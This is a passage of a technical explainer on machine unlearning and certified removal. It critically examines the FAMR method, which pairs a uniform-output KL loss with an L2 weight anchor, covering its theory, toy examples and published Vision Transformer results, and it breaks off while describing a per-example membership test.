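# Uniform-output unlearning with an L2 anchor, and what it can certify

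## What does it mean to make a model forget, and to certify it?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, 2022) traces the term to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang. Much of the interest since then comes from Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people demand that companies erase their personal data. Researchers often read the article as also covering models trained on that data, though *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that lawyers and scholars still dispute this.

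Deleting a record from a database does not change a model already trained on it. Training adjusts all of a network's weights using all of the examples, so no single weight stores a single example, and there is no obvious part of the model to delete.

The *forget set* is the data whose influence someone wants to remove, and the *retain set* is the rest of the training data. Training on both sets gives the *original model*, with weights θ0. Running the same training from scratch on the retain set alone gives the *retrained model*, with weights w*.

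The retrained model is the usual standard of success because its training never included the forget set, so nothing in its weights can have come from that data. This standard also avoids having to define what "influence" looks like inside a network. But Mercuri and colleagues note that a modern deep model can take several weeks and millions of dollars to train, and deletion requests do not arrive all at once. Splitting the training data into shards, with a separate network for each, makes retraining less expensive because a request then means retraining one network out of several. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) judge in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that this may still be too expensive for some. Most practical methods therefore use approximate unlearning, which starts from θ0 and adjusts it to try to reach a model as good as w*.

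### Reading a classifier's output

Many unlearning methods, and most tests of them, work on a classifier's predictions, so it helps to have the standard measures in hand.

A classifier with C classes produces C raw scores, called logits: z₁ to z_C. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

A network that sorts images into ten classes might give an image probability 0.99 for "cat" and split the remaining 0.01 equally among the other nine classes, about 0.0011 each. A logit of 6.79 for "cat" and zero for every other class produces this prediction. Ten equal logits would give every class 0.1. That distribution, 1/C for each of C classes, is the *uniform target*, written u.

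Cross-entropy is the usual training loss. For an image whose correct class is y it equals −ln p_y, so it is small when the network puts high probability on the right answer and large when it does not. Entropy, −Σ p_i ln p_i, measures how spread out a prediction is and needs no correct answer at all. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another. From the uniform target to the prediction it is

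KL(u ‖ p) = Σ_i u_i ln(u_i / p_i)

With natural logarithms, the two predictions compare like this:

| Measure | 0.99 on "cat" | Uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy if the image is a cat | 0.01 | 2.30 |
| Cross-entropy if it is one of the other nine | 6.80 | 2.30 |
| Entropy | 0.08 | 2.30 |
| KL(u ‖ p) | 3.82 | 0 |

The order of the arguments in the KL divergence matters. For the confident prediction, KL(p ‖ u) is 2.22 and KL(u ‖ p) is 3.82. The second is larger because it divides 0.1 by the predicted probability of each class, which is near zero for nine of the classes.

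Low accuracy is also different from high uncertainty. A network that labels every cat a dog with probability 0.99 has zero accuracy on cats, but its entropy is as low as before. Anyone who noticed the pattern could infer the right label from the wrong one.

### Three aims under one word

People who say a model should "forget" may want it to match the retrained model, to give no useful prediction on the forget set, or to keep no recoverable information about that set in its weights. A model can meet one of these aims without meeting the others.

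The classical aim is to match the retrained model, and Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that language-model researchers should use the term "machine unlearning" only for this. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) explain in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that a retrained model may still classify some of the forgotten examples correctly because it has learned from similar ones, in which case the unlearned model should too. They would call this aim "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour, of which the forget set is only a sample. The two goals coincide when the forget set contains every training example of the concept, as when someone deletes an entire class from an image classifier.

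The goal of giving no useful prediction concerns a model's outputs, and it can matter even when the training data is irrelevant. Ashiq, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Uncertainty on Open-Weight Models for Test-Time Privacy in Image Recognition*, imagine a person who posts a photo of a harmless birthmark to a health forum. A compression error distorts the image, an insurer scrapes it, and a public skin-disease model confidently labels it melanoma. Retraining without the photo may well not change the label. A model that is maximally uncertain about that one image would help this person, and Ashiq and colleagues call this protection *test-time privacy*. They state that their method is not an unlearning algorithm, and they would not count it as a failure if an outsider worked out that the photo belonged to the forget set.

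The demand that nothing recoverable remain in the weights concerns what a determined person could extract. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines *deletion* as the removal of a class's features from every layer of a network, and *suppression* as hiding them only at the output while they survive inside. A model can pass the usual output tests in either case. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) makes the same distinction between seeming to forget and resisting recovery.

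A model retrained without the forgotten data is the usual reference for unlearning, yet it can still fail a test of recoverability. Jang and colleagues took image classifiers pretrained on a large general collection of pictures and retrained them on a ten-class dataset with the "bird" class left out. Accuracy on birds was zero, but it rose above 95% when they inserted amplified bird features from the original model at an intermediate layer. The pretraining had presumably supplied much of what a bird detector needs, and filtering the later dataset, however carefully, would not remove it. The experiment does not settle whether a model retrained from random weights would behave the same way.

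The reverse mismatch is easy to build with a filter that sits in front of the original model and returns 0.1 for every class whenever the input belongs to the forget set. The predictions on those inputs are now useless, but the weights are unchanged, and anyone who has downloaded them can discard the filter.

### Certified unlearning

Of the three aims, matching the retrained model has the most developed formal guarantee. Training is random because the seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data, so a different seed gives slightly different final weights. Retraining therefore yields a distribution over models, and the guarantee compares distributions.

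Write D for the training data, D_f for the forget set and D_r for the retain set. Let A be the training procedure and U the unlearning procedure, which takes the original model, the data and the forget set and returns new weights. U satisfies *(ε, δ)-certified unlearning* for A if, for every forget set D_f and every set T of possible models,

Pr[U(A(D), D, D_f) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D_r) ∈ T] + δ

Pr[A(D_r) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), D, D_f) ∈ T] + δ

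The set T can represent any test an outsider might devise. Suppose an inspector flags a model as having once seen the forget set whenever its weights fall in T. If the inequalities hold, the inspector flags unlearned and retrained models about equally often. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, an inspector who flags 20% of retrained models can flag at most 22.1% of unlearned ones. The parameter δ is a small allowance for cases in which the e^ε limit fails. When ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact.

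*A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (2024) derives a lower bound on the inspector's total error, which makes it easier to judge how small ε has to be. The total error is the false-alarm rate plus the miss rate. It is 1 for blind guessing and 0 for a perfect test. Under the guarantee, it cannot fall below (2 − 2δ)/(e^ε + 1). With δ = 0, this bound is 0.95 for ε = 0.1 and 0.54 for ε = 1, but only 0.013 for ε = 5, which allows an almost perfect test. The bound applies to every test on the unlearned model, including *membership inference*, the attempt to tell from a model's behaviour whether given data helped to train it.

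*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) introduced this definition for removing a single example, and later work extended it to sets. It also explains why it is not enough for the unlearned weights to be close to w*. For example, a linear model might have one weight per training example, with each weight exactly zero unless its example was in the data. If an unlearning method shrinks one of these weights to 0.0001, the model is very close to the retrained one, but the nonzero weight still proves that the example was in the data.

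Papers differ in what they put on the retrained side of the inequalities. Guo and colleagues use ordinary retraining. Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data*, follow a common variant in which the unlearning procedure also runs on the retrained model, with nothing to delete. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, allow any reference procedure that takes only the retain set. A procedure that discarded the model and returned all-zero weights would satisfy both of these looser definitions with ε = δ = 0, and the resulting classifier would give a uniform prediction for every input. Certified unlearning bounds the forget set's influence but doesn't guarantee that the model is still useful.

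### What makes a statement a certificate

Papers on unlearning use the word "certified" with varying strictness. Mercuri and colleagues describe a certificate of unlearning as a set of verifiable claims that an outsider can recompute and analyse, and they hold that experimental results alone are not enough. It follows that a certificate has to name the property it guarantees, state the assumptions under which the guarantee holds, and rest on quantities that somebody can compute or check.

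The certificate of Guo and colleagues has all of these. The property is (ε, δ)-certified removal. The certificate assumes a linear classifier with a convex loss and a penalty on large weights, and it assumes that inputs and gradients stay within known limits. The quantity to compute is an upper bound on the *gradient residual*, which is the gradient of the retain-set training loss at the unlearned weights. The residual is zero at the retrained model, so its size indicates how far the unlearning step fell short, and random noise of matching scale hides the shortfall. For logistic regression with n training examples and penalty strength r, their worst-case bound after removing one example is 1/(r²(n − 1)). A company can calculate this bound without retraining the model, and an auditor can repeat the calculation.

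Deep networks do not have convex losses, so in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) instead assume that the loss has gradients and second derivatives that vary at a limited rate, and they confine the weights to a ball of fixed radius during training. Their bound on the distance to the retrained model contains these rate limits and the radius, so applying the certificate to a particular network requires knowing or estimating them.

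The certified property can also vary. Ashiq and colleagues certify closeness to a model that balances uniform predictions on protected images against accuracy on the rest. This certificate is valid, but it does not show that a model matches a retrained one.

Thudi and colleagues show that training on two different datasets can lead to practically the same weights, even when one of the datasets lacks the data to be forgotten. An auditor therefore cannot use the final weights to prove that a model has unlearned anything, and has to examine the procedure that produced them instead. This is a strong objection to definitions based on the position of a single set of weights. It is a weaker objection to the (ε, δ) definition, which already concerns procedures, though an outsider would still need evidence that the company ran the procedure it described.

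Tests can still show that a claim is false. Sarmasarkar and colleagues built an audit that trains and unlearns a model many times with different forget sets, guesses from each result which data had been in the forget set, and converts the success rate into a lower bound on ε. The bounds were very small for two methods with proofs. For methods without proofs, such as gradient ascent on the forget set or further training on the retain set, the bounds often exceeded 50 or 60, and an ε that large gives no protection. A small bound does not prove that a method works, since a better way of guessing might give a larger one.

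In *Train Once, Forget Precisely*, Sanga, Singh and Dubey (2025) proposed Forget-Aligned Model Reconstruction (FAMR). FAMR pushes an image classifier's predictions on the forget set toward the uniform target, while an *anchor*, a penalty on squared distance from θ0, keeps the weights near their original values. Sanga et al. call the method certifiable because the gradient of the forgetting loss exactly balances the gradient of the anchor at the optimum, and they take this balance to ensure that no influence of the forgotten data remains.

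## How does the uniform-output objective with an anchor work?

FAMR treats forgetting as a single minimisation over the network's weights θ. The quantity to minimise is the *anchored objective*:

J(θ) = L_forget(θ) + (λ/2) ||θ − θ0||²

L_forget(θ) = Σ KL(u ‖ p_θ(x)), summed over the images x in the forget set

Here p_θ(x) is the network's prediction for image x at weights θ. The forgetting loss L_forget is zero when every prediction on the forget set is uniform, and positive otherwise. The distance ||θ − θ0||, called the *drift*, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the weights. The positive number λ sets how heavily the objective penalizes drift.

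Sanga and colleagues minimise J by gradient descent. The algorithm starts at θ = θ0 and repeats these steps a fixed number of times, with learning rate η:

1. Draw a batch of images from the forget set.
2. Run the network on them and compute the softmax probabilities.
3. Compute the gradient of the forgetting loss, g_forget.
4. Compute the gradient of the anchor, g_anchor = λ(θ − θ0).
5. Replace θ with θ − η(g_forget + g_anchor).

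The uniform target is the same for every image, so the loss ignores the labels. It also doesn't use the retain set, so someone who has only the trained weights and the data to forget can run the procedure even when the rest of the training data is no longer available. However, nothing in J measures accuracy on the retain set, and the anchor is the only protection for it. The anchor's gradient is zero on the first step, because the weights have not moved yet, and then grows in proportion to their distance from the original weights.

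A variant for forgetting a visual style uses the network's internal features instead of its predictions. It computes a Gram matrix, which measures how strongly each pair of features occurs together in an image. It then penalises the squared distance between that matrix and a neutral one, such as the average across classes. The general form of L_forget is a weighted sum of the uniform-target loss and this style loss.

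Sanga and colleagues state a convergence theorem for smooth, strongly convex objectives, which curve upward in every direction like a bowl. For these objectives, each step multiplies the distance to the optimum by at most 1 − ηλ. Their experiments used η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, which gives a factor of 0.99999, so the theorem guarantees that the distance will halve only after about 69,000 steps. Ten passes through the 500 training images of one class in CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs, give at most 5,000 steps. Descent may well be faster than this worst case, but the theorem does not show that a run of this length ends near the optimum, and it does not apply to deep networks, whose loss is not convex.

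### The gradient of the forgetting loss

Substituting the softmax formula into the KL divergence gives an expression in the logits alone:

KL(u ‖ p) = ln Σ_j exp(z_j) − (1/C) Σ_i z_i − ln C

The derivative of the first term with respect to the logit z_k is p_k, and the derivative of the second is −1/C. The gradient with respect to the logits is therefore

p − u

For the ten-class prediction with 0.99 on "cat", the gradient is 0.89 for the cat logit and about −0.099 for each of the other nine. Gradient descent lowers the cat logit and raises the rest, using backpropagation to compute the weight changes that do this. The gradient shrinks as the prediction flattens and reaches zero at the uniform target. Gradient ascent on the forget set has no such stopping point, because the training loss it increases has no upper bound.

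Several related methods use the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(p ‖ u), which equals ln C minus the entropy of the prediction. Minimising it is the same as maximising entropy. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, give the gradient of the entropy, from which the gradient of KL(p ‖ u) follows:

p_k (ln p_k + H), where H is the entropy of p

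For the same cat prediction, this gradient is only 0.067 on the cat logit, about a thirteenth of the gradient in FAMR's direction. If the probability of "cat" is 0.9999, the gradient is 0.90 in FAMR's direction and about 0.001 in the other. The two gradients are almost identical once the prediction is close to uniform, so the choice of direction mainly affects how forgetting starts.

Although its gradient fades, KL(p ‖ u) always lies between 0 and ln C. *Multi-Objective Reference-Aligned Machine Unlearning* (Khosrowshahli, Asobiela and colleagues, 2026) uses this divergence and credits the bound with keeping optimisation stable. KL(u ‖ p) grows without limit as any class's probability approaches zero, but its gradient is still bounded because no component of p − u can exceed 1 in size. *WSS-CL* (2025), an unlearning method for image classifiers, also uses KL(p ‖ u), and *A Closer Look at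 Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies it to each predicted token, with the whole vocabulary as the set of classes.

### A model with one weight

A classifier with two classes and a single weight is enough to show what λ does. Let the weight θ itself be the logit for the one image to forget, so that the correct class has probability σ(θ) = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). Suppose θ0 = 4, which gives an original probability of 0.982. The uniform target is now 0.5, and the gradient of the forgetting loss is σ(θ) − 0.5. At the optimum it equals the pull of the anchor:

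σ(θ) − 0.5 = λ(4 − θ)

The left side rises with θ and the right side falls, so there is exactly one solution for each λ.

| λ | θ at the optimum | Probability of the correct class | Drift | Forgetting loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4 | 0.982 | 0 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 3.95 | 0.981 | 0.05 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 3.53 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 1.24 | 0.78 | 2.76 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 3.85 | 0.003 |

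A large λ leaves the model almost unchanged and still confident. A small λ brings the prediction close to uniform but moves the weight nearly to zero. If a retained image depended on the same weight in the same way, its prediction would also become nearly uniform, and the objective would include no penalty for that beyond the one for drift.

No positive λ gives an exactly uniform prediction here, and the same holds for a full network. If every prediction on the forget set were uniform, the gradient of the forgetting loss would be zero, leaving only the anchor's gradient, which is zero only at θ0. Training could therefore converge to such weights only if they equaled θ0, which would require the original model to be uniform on the forget set already.

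The direction of the KL divergence matters more when the original model is extremely confident. With θ0 = 8 (a probability of 0.9997) and λ = 0.01, FAMR's loss brings the probability down to 0.58. With KL(p ‖ u) instead, gradient descent in small steps stops at θ ≈ 7.63, where the probability is still 0.9995. The objective has a much lower minimum near θ = 0.3, but the early gradient is too weak to overcome the anchor and reach it. Without an anchor, descent on the same loss would be slow at first but not get stuck. FAMR's choice of direction is therefore sensible for an anchored method.

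### How far can the weights move?

The anchor does guarantee a limit on drift, and the proof takes two lines. At θ0 the anchor term is zero, so J(θ0) = L_forget(θ0). A minimiser θ* cannot have a higher objective than the starting point, which means

L_forget(θ*) + (λ/2) ||θ* − θ0||² ≤ L_forget(θ0)

The forgetting loss is never negative, so dropping it from the left side and rearranging gives

||θ* − θ0|| ≤ √(2 L_forget(θ0) / λ)

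The argument holds for any weights whose objective is no higher than at the start, including those from a run that stopped early. It doesn't require convexity or that θ* be a minimiser. Everything on the right-hand side can be computed before unlearning begins.

The bound can be loose. In the one-weight example, λ = 0.1 allows a drift of 5.15, while the actual drift is 2.76. With λ = 0.01, the bound is 16.3 and the actual drift is 3.85. The bound also depends on the size of the forget set, because L_forget is a sum. For 500 images, each with the earlier 0.99 prediction, the initial loss is about 1,910, and λ = 0.1 allows a drift of 195. An implementation that averaged the loss over the 500 images would need a λ 500 times smaller to reach the same optimum. A value of λ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the forget set and whether the loss is summed or averaged over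 it.

An appendix by Sanga and colleagues offers a guarantee of a similar kind, Proposition .2. It holds that for any ε > 0 there is some λ > 0 for which the solution satisfies

||θ* − θ0|| ≤ ε and L_forget(θ*) ≤ L_forget(θ0)

They call the second inequality the forgetting condition. The proposition is true, and the drift bound shows that any λ of at least 2 L_forget(θ0)/ε² is sufficient. But an unchanged model also satisfies both inequalities, because its drift is zero and its forgetting loss stays the same. In the one-weight example, λ = 10 satisfies them for ε = 0.05, though the probability falls only from 0.982 to 0.981. The forgetting condition only rules out an increase in the forgetting loss, so it does not require any forgetting.

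Another proposition in the same appendix guarantees that some λ makes the predictions as close to uniform as desired. In the example, this requires a small λ and results in a drift of almost 4. The two propositions are compatible because λ can be chosen separately for each, but they do not guarantee a small drift and a near-uniform prediction at the same time.

### Equal drift, unequal damage

Even when drift is small, it is a poor measure of how much predictions on the retain set change. For example, a classifier might compute its logit as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two features of an image. If the image to forget has features (1, 1), lowering either weight by 1 reduces its logit by 1. Both changes therefore give the same forgetting loss and the same drift, so the anchored objective has the same value for each. But if a retained image has features (3, 0) and a logit of 2, which is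 a probability of 0.88, lowering w₂ has no effect on it, while lowering w₁ reduces its probability to 0.27.

FAMR would produce something in between. For a given change in the forgotten image's logit, the squared penalty is smallest when the change is split equally between the two weights, so each falls by 0.5. The retained image's probability drops to 0.62. Changing only w₂ would have avoided this damage, but finding that change requires some information about the retained image.

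Real networks can move in many more directions than the one-weight model. *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (Li, Grandvalet and Davoine, 2018) analyses the same anchor using a quadratic approximation to the loss. Applied to FAMR, the result is that in a direction where the forgetting loss has curvature h, the weights move a fraction h/(h + λ) of the way from θ0 to the minimum of the forgetting loss. With λ = 0.1, this is 91% where h = 1 and 9% where h = 0.01. For the one-weight model with λ = 0.1, the approximation gives 71%, reasonably close to the exact answer of 69%. The formula does not include the curvature of the retain-set loss, so the weights may move furthest in the directions that matter most for retained images.

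Conversely, weights can move a long way without changing the network's predictions. In a network with ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through and set negative ones to zero, multiplying a layer's incoming weights and biases by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves every prediction the same. As Pereyra and colleagues put it, output distributions have a natural scale, whereas the significance of one weight depends on the values of the others.

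In *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018) measured both weight distance and output distance while training a small image classifier. A given movement of the weights changed the outputs more in early epochs than in late ones. Between successive epochs, the two distances were negatively correlated for most of training. Their ratio settled to a steady value once test error stopped improving, which is mildly encouraging for FAMR because unlearning starts from a trained model. But that ratio was measured during ordinary training, and pushing the model toward uniform predictions may move the weights in quite different directions.

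In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) found that the direction of a weight change clearly mattered. They added random noise to the weights of a network that played the Atari game Breakout. The network's score dropped less when the noise was mainly on weights with low Fisher information than when it was spread equally over all weights. Fisher information estimates a weight's importance by measuring how sensitive the network's outputs are to it. The estimate was imperfect, since noise restricted to weights it marked as having no effect still lowered the score.

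Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare a quadratic anchor to a spring and argue that the spring should be stiffer for weights that matter more to the old task. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, multiplies each weight's squared change by its Fisher information. When they trained a network on a series of scrambled-digit tasks, an equally stiff anchor on every weight reduced forgetting but prevented the network from learning the new task properly. With the Fisher-weighted anchor, the network learned the new task and retained its old skills.

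Li and colleagues found much less difference between a plain anchor and Fisher weighting. They fine-tuned networks on new image collections, then retested them on the original task. With an ordinary penalty that pulls weights toward zero, accuracy on the original task fell by 14 to 24 percentage points. An anchor that pulls all weights toward their starting values with equal stiffness reduced the drop to between 3.6 and 5.3 points, and Fisher weighting reduced it only slightly further, to between 3.2 and 4.9. This is good evidence that a plain anchor can preserve much of a network's original performance without any of the original data. However, the new tasks were closely related to the old ones, such as telling dog breeds apart after training on general photographs, so they could reuse existing features. Making a network uncertain about dogs might require disrupting features that it also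 uses for wolves.

In their unlearning paper *Learn to Forget*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020) penalised changes to the model's weights and reported that treating all changes equally blocked some useful ones while letting harmful ones through. They then weighted the penalty by each weight's effect on a small sample of retained data, under 1% of the training set. In one image experiment with the equal penalty, a membership test no longer recognised 88% of the forget-set images it had recognised before, and accuracy fell by 3.5 points. With the weighted penalty, the figures were 98% and 3.3 points. Results on film reviews were similar, but on a news dataset the weighted penalty led to more forgetting and a larger loss of accuracy. FAMR could weight its penalty in this way, but it would then need retained data or importance estimates saved from training.

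### Where the ingredients came from

Both parts of the anchored objective predate FAMR. Li and colleagues trace shrinking estimates toward a chosen point to Stein's work in statistics, and its use in transfer learning to papers from 2006 onward. Their penalty, (α/2)||w − w0||², is the same as FAMR's anchor except for notation.

The uniform target started as a way to prevent overfitting. Pereyra and colleagues added a *confidence penalty*, which penalizes low-entropy outputs, to the usual loss on all the training data. They showed that it differs from label smoothing only in the direction of the KL divergence. Label smoothing is an older technique that mixes a little of the uniform distribution into each training label.

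*Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2017) applied the uniform target only to images unlike the training data, minimising KL(u ‖ p) on them so that low confidence would flag unfamiliar inputs. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) did the same by fine-tuning classifiers that were already trained, which is very close to what FAMR does to a forget set. Both objectives also include the ordinary loss on normal training data, which directly protects accuracy.

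Hendrycks and colleagues also found that low confidence spread to kinds of outlier the network had not seen during fine-tuning. For example, a house-number classifier fine-tuned on natural photographs could detect emojis as anomalies. This spread is the aim of outlier detection, but it is a reason for caution in unlearning, because uncertainty about the forget set may spread to similar images that the network should still recognise.

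Liu and colleagues considered the uniform target for unlearning in 2020. They defined it as the ideal for data unrelated to the classifier's task, but trained toward average predictions on real unseen data because networks rarely produce uniform predictions.

The closest predecessor is a method by Tang, Gao and colleagues, in *Unlearning From Weakly Supervised Learning* (2024). It too uses only the forget set and a squared penalty on distance from the original weights. For each image to forget, it keeps the original logits of all the wrong classes as targets and lowers the target for the correct class to

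ln( (1/(C − 1)) Σ exp(z_j) ), summed over the wrong classes j

This gives the correct class a probability of exactly 1/C. The method then fits the network's logits to these targets by squared error. Tang and colleagues call this a convex regression, though it is convex only in the logits, not in the weights of a deep network.

Tang and colleagues use a non-uniform target. If the original model gives an image 0.99 for "cat", 0.008 for "dog" and 0.002 to the other eight classes combined, the new target gives "cat" 0.1 and "dog" 0.72, so the network confidently answers with its former second choice. FAMR's loss flattens the whole distribution, which matters if the aim is to avoid any confident prediction. On CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, Tang and colleagues reduced accuracy on one class to almost zero. Accuracy on the remaining training data was 98.5% when they unlearned a fifth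 of the class and 95.5% when they unlearned all of it, compared with 99.3% for the original model on its whole training set.

A later method by Khosrowshahli and colleagues can use a uniform target, but it trains directly on the retain set instead of using an anchor.

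## What did the published test of the method find?

Sanga and colleagues tested FAMR on Vision Transformers (ViTs), networks that cut an image into patches and process them as a sequence. They started with four sizes of network, from ViT-Tiny to ViT-Large, already trained to classify the thousand classes of photographs in ImageNet-1K. They fine-tuned each one for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, on either CIFAR-100 or ImageNet-100, which each have a hundred classes. They then picked one class at random and ran FAMR on it for 10 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.0001 and λ = 0.1. The abstract lists CIFAR-10 as one of the datasets, but this looks like a mistake, since the experiments section and the conclusion both list CIFAR-100.

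The results below are for the networks after unlearning. The last three columns are averages over the forget set, and the bottom row gives the values for an exactly uniform prediction.

| Network | Accuracy, retained classes (%) | Accuracy, forgotten class (%) | Cross-entropy | Entropy | KL from original predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ViT-Tiny | 70.1 | 1.3 | 3.42 | 2.21 | 2.41 |
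| CIFAR-100, ViT-Small | 72.5 | 0.9 | 3.55 | 2.33 | 2.77 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-Base | 73.8 | 0.0 | 3.91 | 2.43 | 3.02 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-Large | 74.2 | 0.0 | 4.02 | 2.49 | 3.10 |
| ImageNet-100, ViT-Tiny | 76.2 | 2.1 | 3.14 | 2.28 | 2.65 |
| ImageNet-100, ViT-Small | 77.4 | 1.1 | 3.49 | 2.45 | 2.93 |
| ImageNet-100, ViT-Base | 79.1 | 0.0 | 3.74 | 2.59 | 3.11 |
| ImageNet-100, ViT-Large | 80.3 | 0.0 | 3.88 | 2.63 | 3.17 |
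| Uniform prediction | – | 1 (chance) | 4.61 | 4.61 | – |

Sanga and colleagues present FAMR as a method for forgetting individual images and visual styles as well, but they tested only whole classes.

### How uncertain did the networks become?

Accuracy on the forgotten class fell almost to zero, and Sanga and colleagues describe the networks as reaching "near-uniform predictions". The entropies contradict this. A uniform prediction over 100 classes has an entropy of ln 100 = 4.61, and the reported averages run from 2.21 to 2.63. These are the entropies of a choice among about 9 to 14 equally likely classes. (This assumes natural logarithms. If the figures are in bits, the predictions are even further from uniform.)

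Average entropy also does not rule out fairly confident answers. A prediction with entropy 2.49, the figure for ViT-Large on CIFAR-100, must give its top class a probability of at least 8%, and could give it as much as 60% if the other 99 classes shared the rest equally. Anyone who wants test-time privacy would need to know the top probability, which the tables do not include.

The cross-entropies suggest that the networks still favour the correct (forgotten) class over a typical wrong class, even though they almost never rank it first. A uniform prediction would score 4.61 here too, and all eight values are lower. The correct class therefore gets an average probability of at least 1.8% to 4.3%, depending on the network, compared with 1% under the uniform target. The tables mark lower cross-entropy as better, although for this objective a value closer to 4.61 would be better.

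Near-zero accuracy on the forgotten class is easy to achieve, so it shows little by itself. The last layer of a classifier normally adds a constant to each class's logit. Lowering the forgotten class's constant by 20 would almost guarantee that the network never chose that class. Accuracy on the retained classes could not fall, because the edit only removes a wrong option for those images. But the edit would leave the network's features intact, as would a filter placed in front of the model.

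### Did training get near the optimum?

At the published settings, the convergence theorem guarantees only that each step multiplies the distance to the optimum by at most 0.99999. A CIFAR-100 run can have at most 5,000 steps, which gives a guaranteed reduction of 5%. That maximum assumes one image per batch, and Sanga and colleagues do not report the batch size. With batches of 100 images, there would be 50 steps and a guaranteed reduction of 0.05%. ImageNet classes have up to about 1,300 training images each, so the guaranteed reduction there is at most 12%.

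Even these small guarantees depend on strong convexity. The paper argues that the anchored objective is strongly convex near θ0 because the anchor is, but this does not follow. The anchor adds an upward curvature of only 0.1 in each direction. The forgetting loss is a sum over 500 images, so an average downward curvature of 0.0002 per image would cancel the anchor's, and nothing about a Vision Transformer rules that out. The theorem also requires η to be at most 1/(L + λ), where L limits how quickly the gradient of the forgetting loss can change, but the paper gives no estimate of L.

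The same arithmetic implies that the anchor did very little in these experiments. Each step multiplies the existing drift by 0.99999 and then adds a new movement of −η times the forgetting gradient. Over 5,000 steps, the anchor therefore undoes at most 5% of any earlier movement. Gradient descent without the anchor would probably have produced nearly the same network, in which case the small learning rate and the short run protected the retained classes. This reasoning assumes the update rule in the published algorithm. An optimiser such as Adam, which rescales the gradients, could give the anchor more weight. The paper does not include a run with λ = 0, which would show how much the anchor contributed.

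These networks also probably did not reach gradient balance, which the certification claim depends on. After 5,000 steps, the anchor's gradient can be at most 5% of the forgetting gradient's average size during the run, so the two can balance only if the forgetting gradient has shrunk to that level by the end. At the logits, the gradient p − u has a length close to 1 for a confident prediction and at least 0.27 for a prediction with entropy 2.49. This is not conclusive, because gradients from different images may partly cancel at the weights, but it suggests that training stopped before the networks reached balance.

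### Missing comparisons

The tables do not include the original networks' accuracy, so readers cannot check the claim that FAMR only slightly reduces accuracy on retained classes. ViT-Large has higher accuracy than ViT-Tiny after unlearning, but larger networks usually start with higher accuracy too.

The test also doesn't compare FAMR with a retrained model or a competing method. *TrustErase* (2026), which proposes another unlearning method, includes both in a similar test. It uses ViT-Base on CIFAR-20, which sorts the CIFAR-100 images into 20 broad categories. Accuracy on the retained categories was 95.7% for the original network and 94.9% for the retrained one. Accuracy on the forgotten category was at most 0.04% for the retrained network and for four of the six unlearning methods. But those four methods' accuracy on the retained categories ranged from 88% to 95%, and their scores on a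 membership test ranged from 1 to 38, compared with 23 for the retrained network. FAMR's near-zero accuracy on the forgotten data would be compatible with any of these outcomes.

For ImageNet-100, even producing a proper retrained model would be difficult. The dataset is ordinarily a subset of ImageNet-1K, so the networks had probably been trained on the forgotten class's labeled images before fine-tuning began. Repeating only the fine-tuning without that class would not produce a network that had never been trained on it. The bird experiment by Jang and colleagues shows that pretraining can supply much of what a later dataset leaves out.

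The KL column has no reference point for the same reason. It measures how far predictions on the forget set moved from the original network's, but retraining would move them too. In *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025) used a similar score to tell unlearned networks from retrained ones, and generally found that the unlearned networks had stayed much closer to the original. Their guesses were right more than 60% of the time for all four methods tested when the forget set was a random sample of CIFAR-10 images, and always right when it was a whole class. Whether a KL of 3.10 is too small, too large or about right depends on the value for a retrained ViT-Large.

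A search for FAMR by name in late 2026 found no replication and no later paper that uses the method. The two tables and accompanying plots appear to be the only published evidence of how it performs.

### Why the choice of membership test matters

Sanga and colleagues did not run a membership test, and a simple one might not have told them much. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, showed how easily such tests overstate forgetting. The tests then common in unlearning papers were population tests, which apply one rule to every image, such as a single threshold on the loss. Hayes and colleagues compared the best of these with a per-example test, U-LiRA, which builds a separate rule for each image:

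1. Train many networks on data that includes the image, and have each one unlearn it.
2. Train as many networks on data without the image.
3. Record the probability p that each network gives the image's correct class, convert it to ln(p/(1 − p)), and fit a bell curve to each of the two groups.
4. Compute the same value for the network under test, and see which curve makes it more likely.

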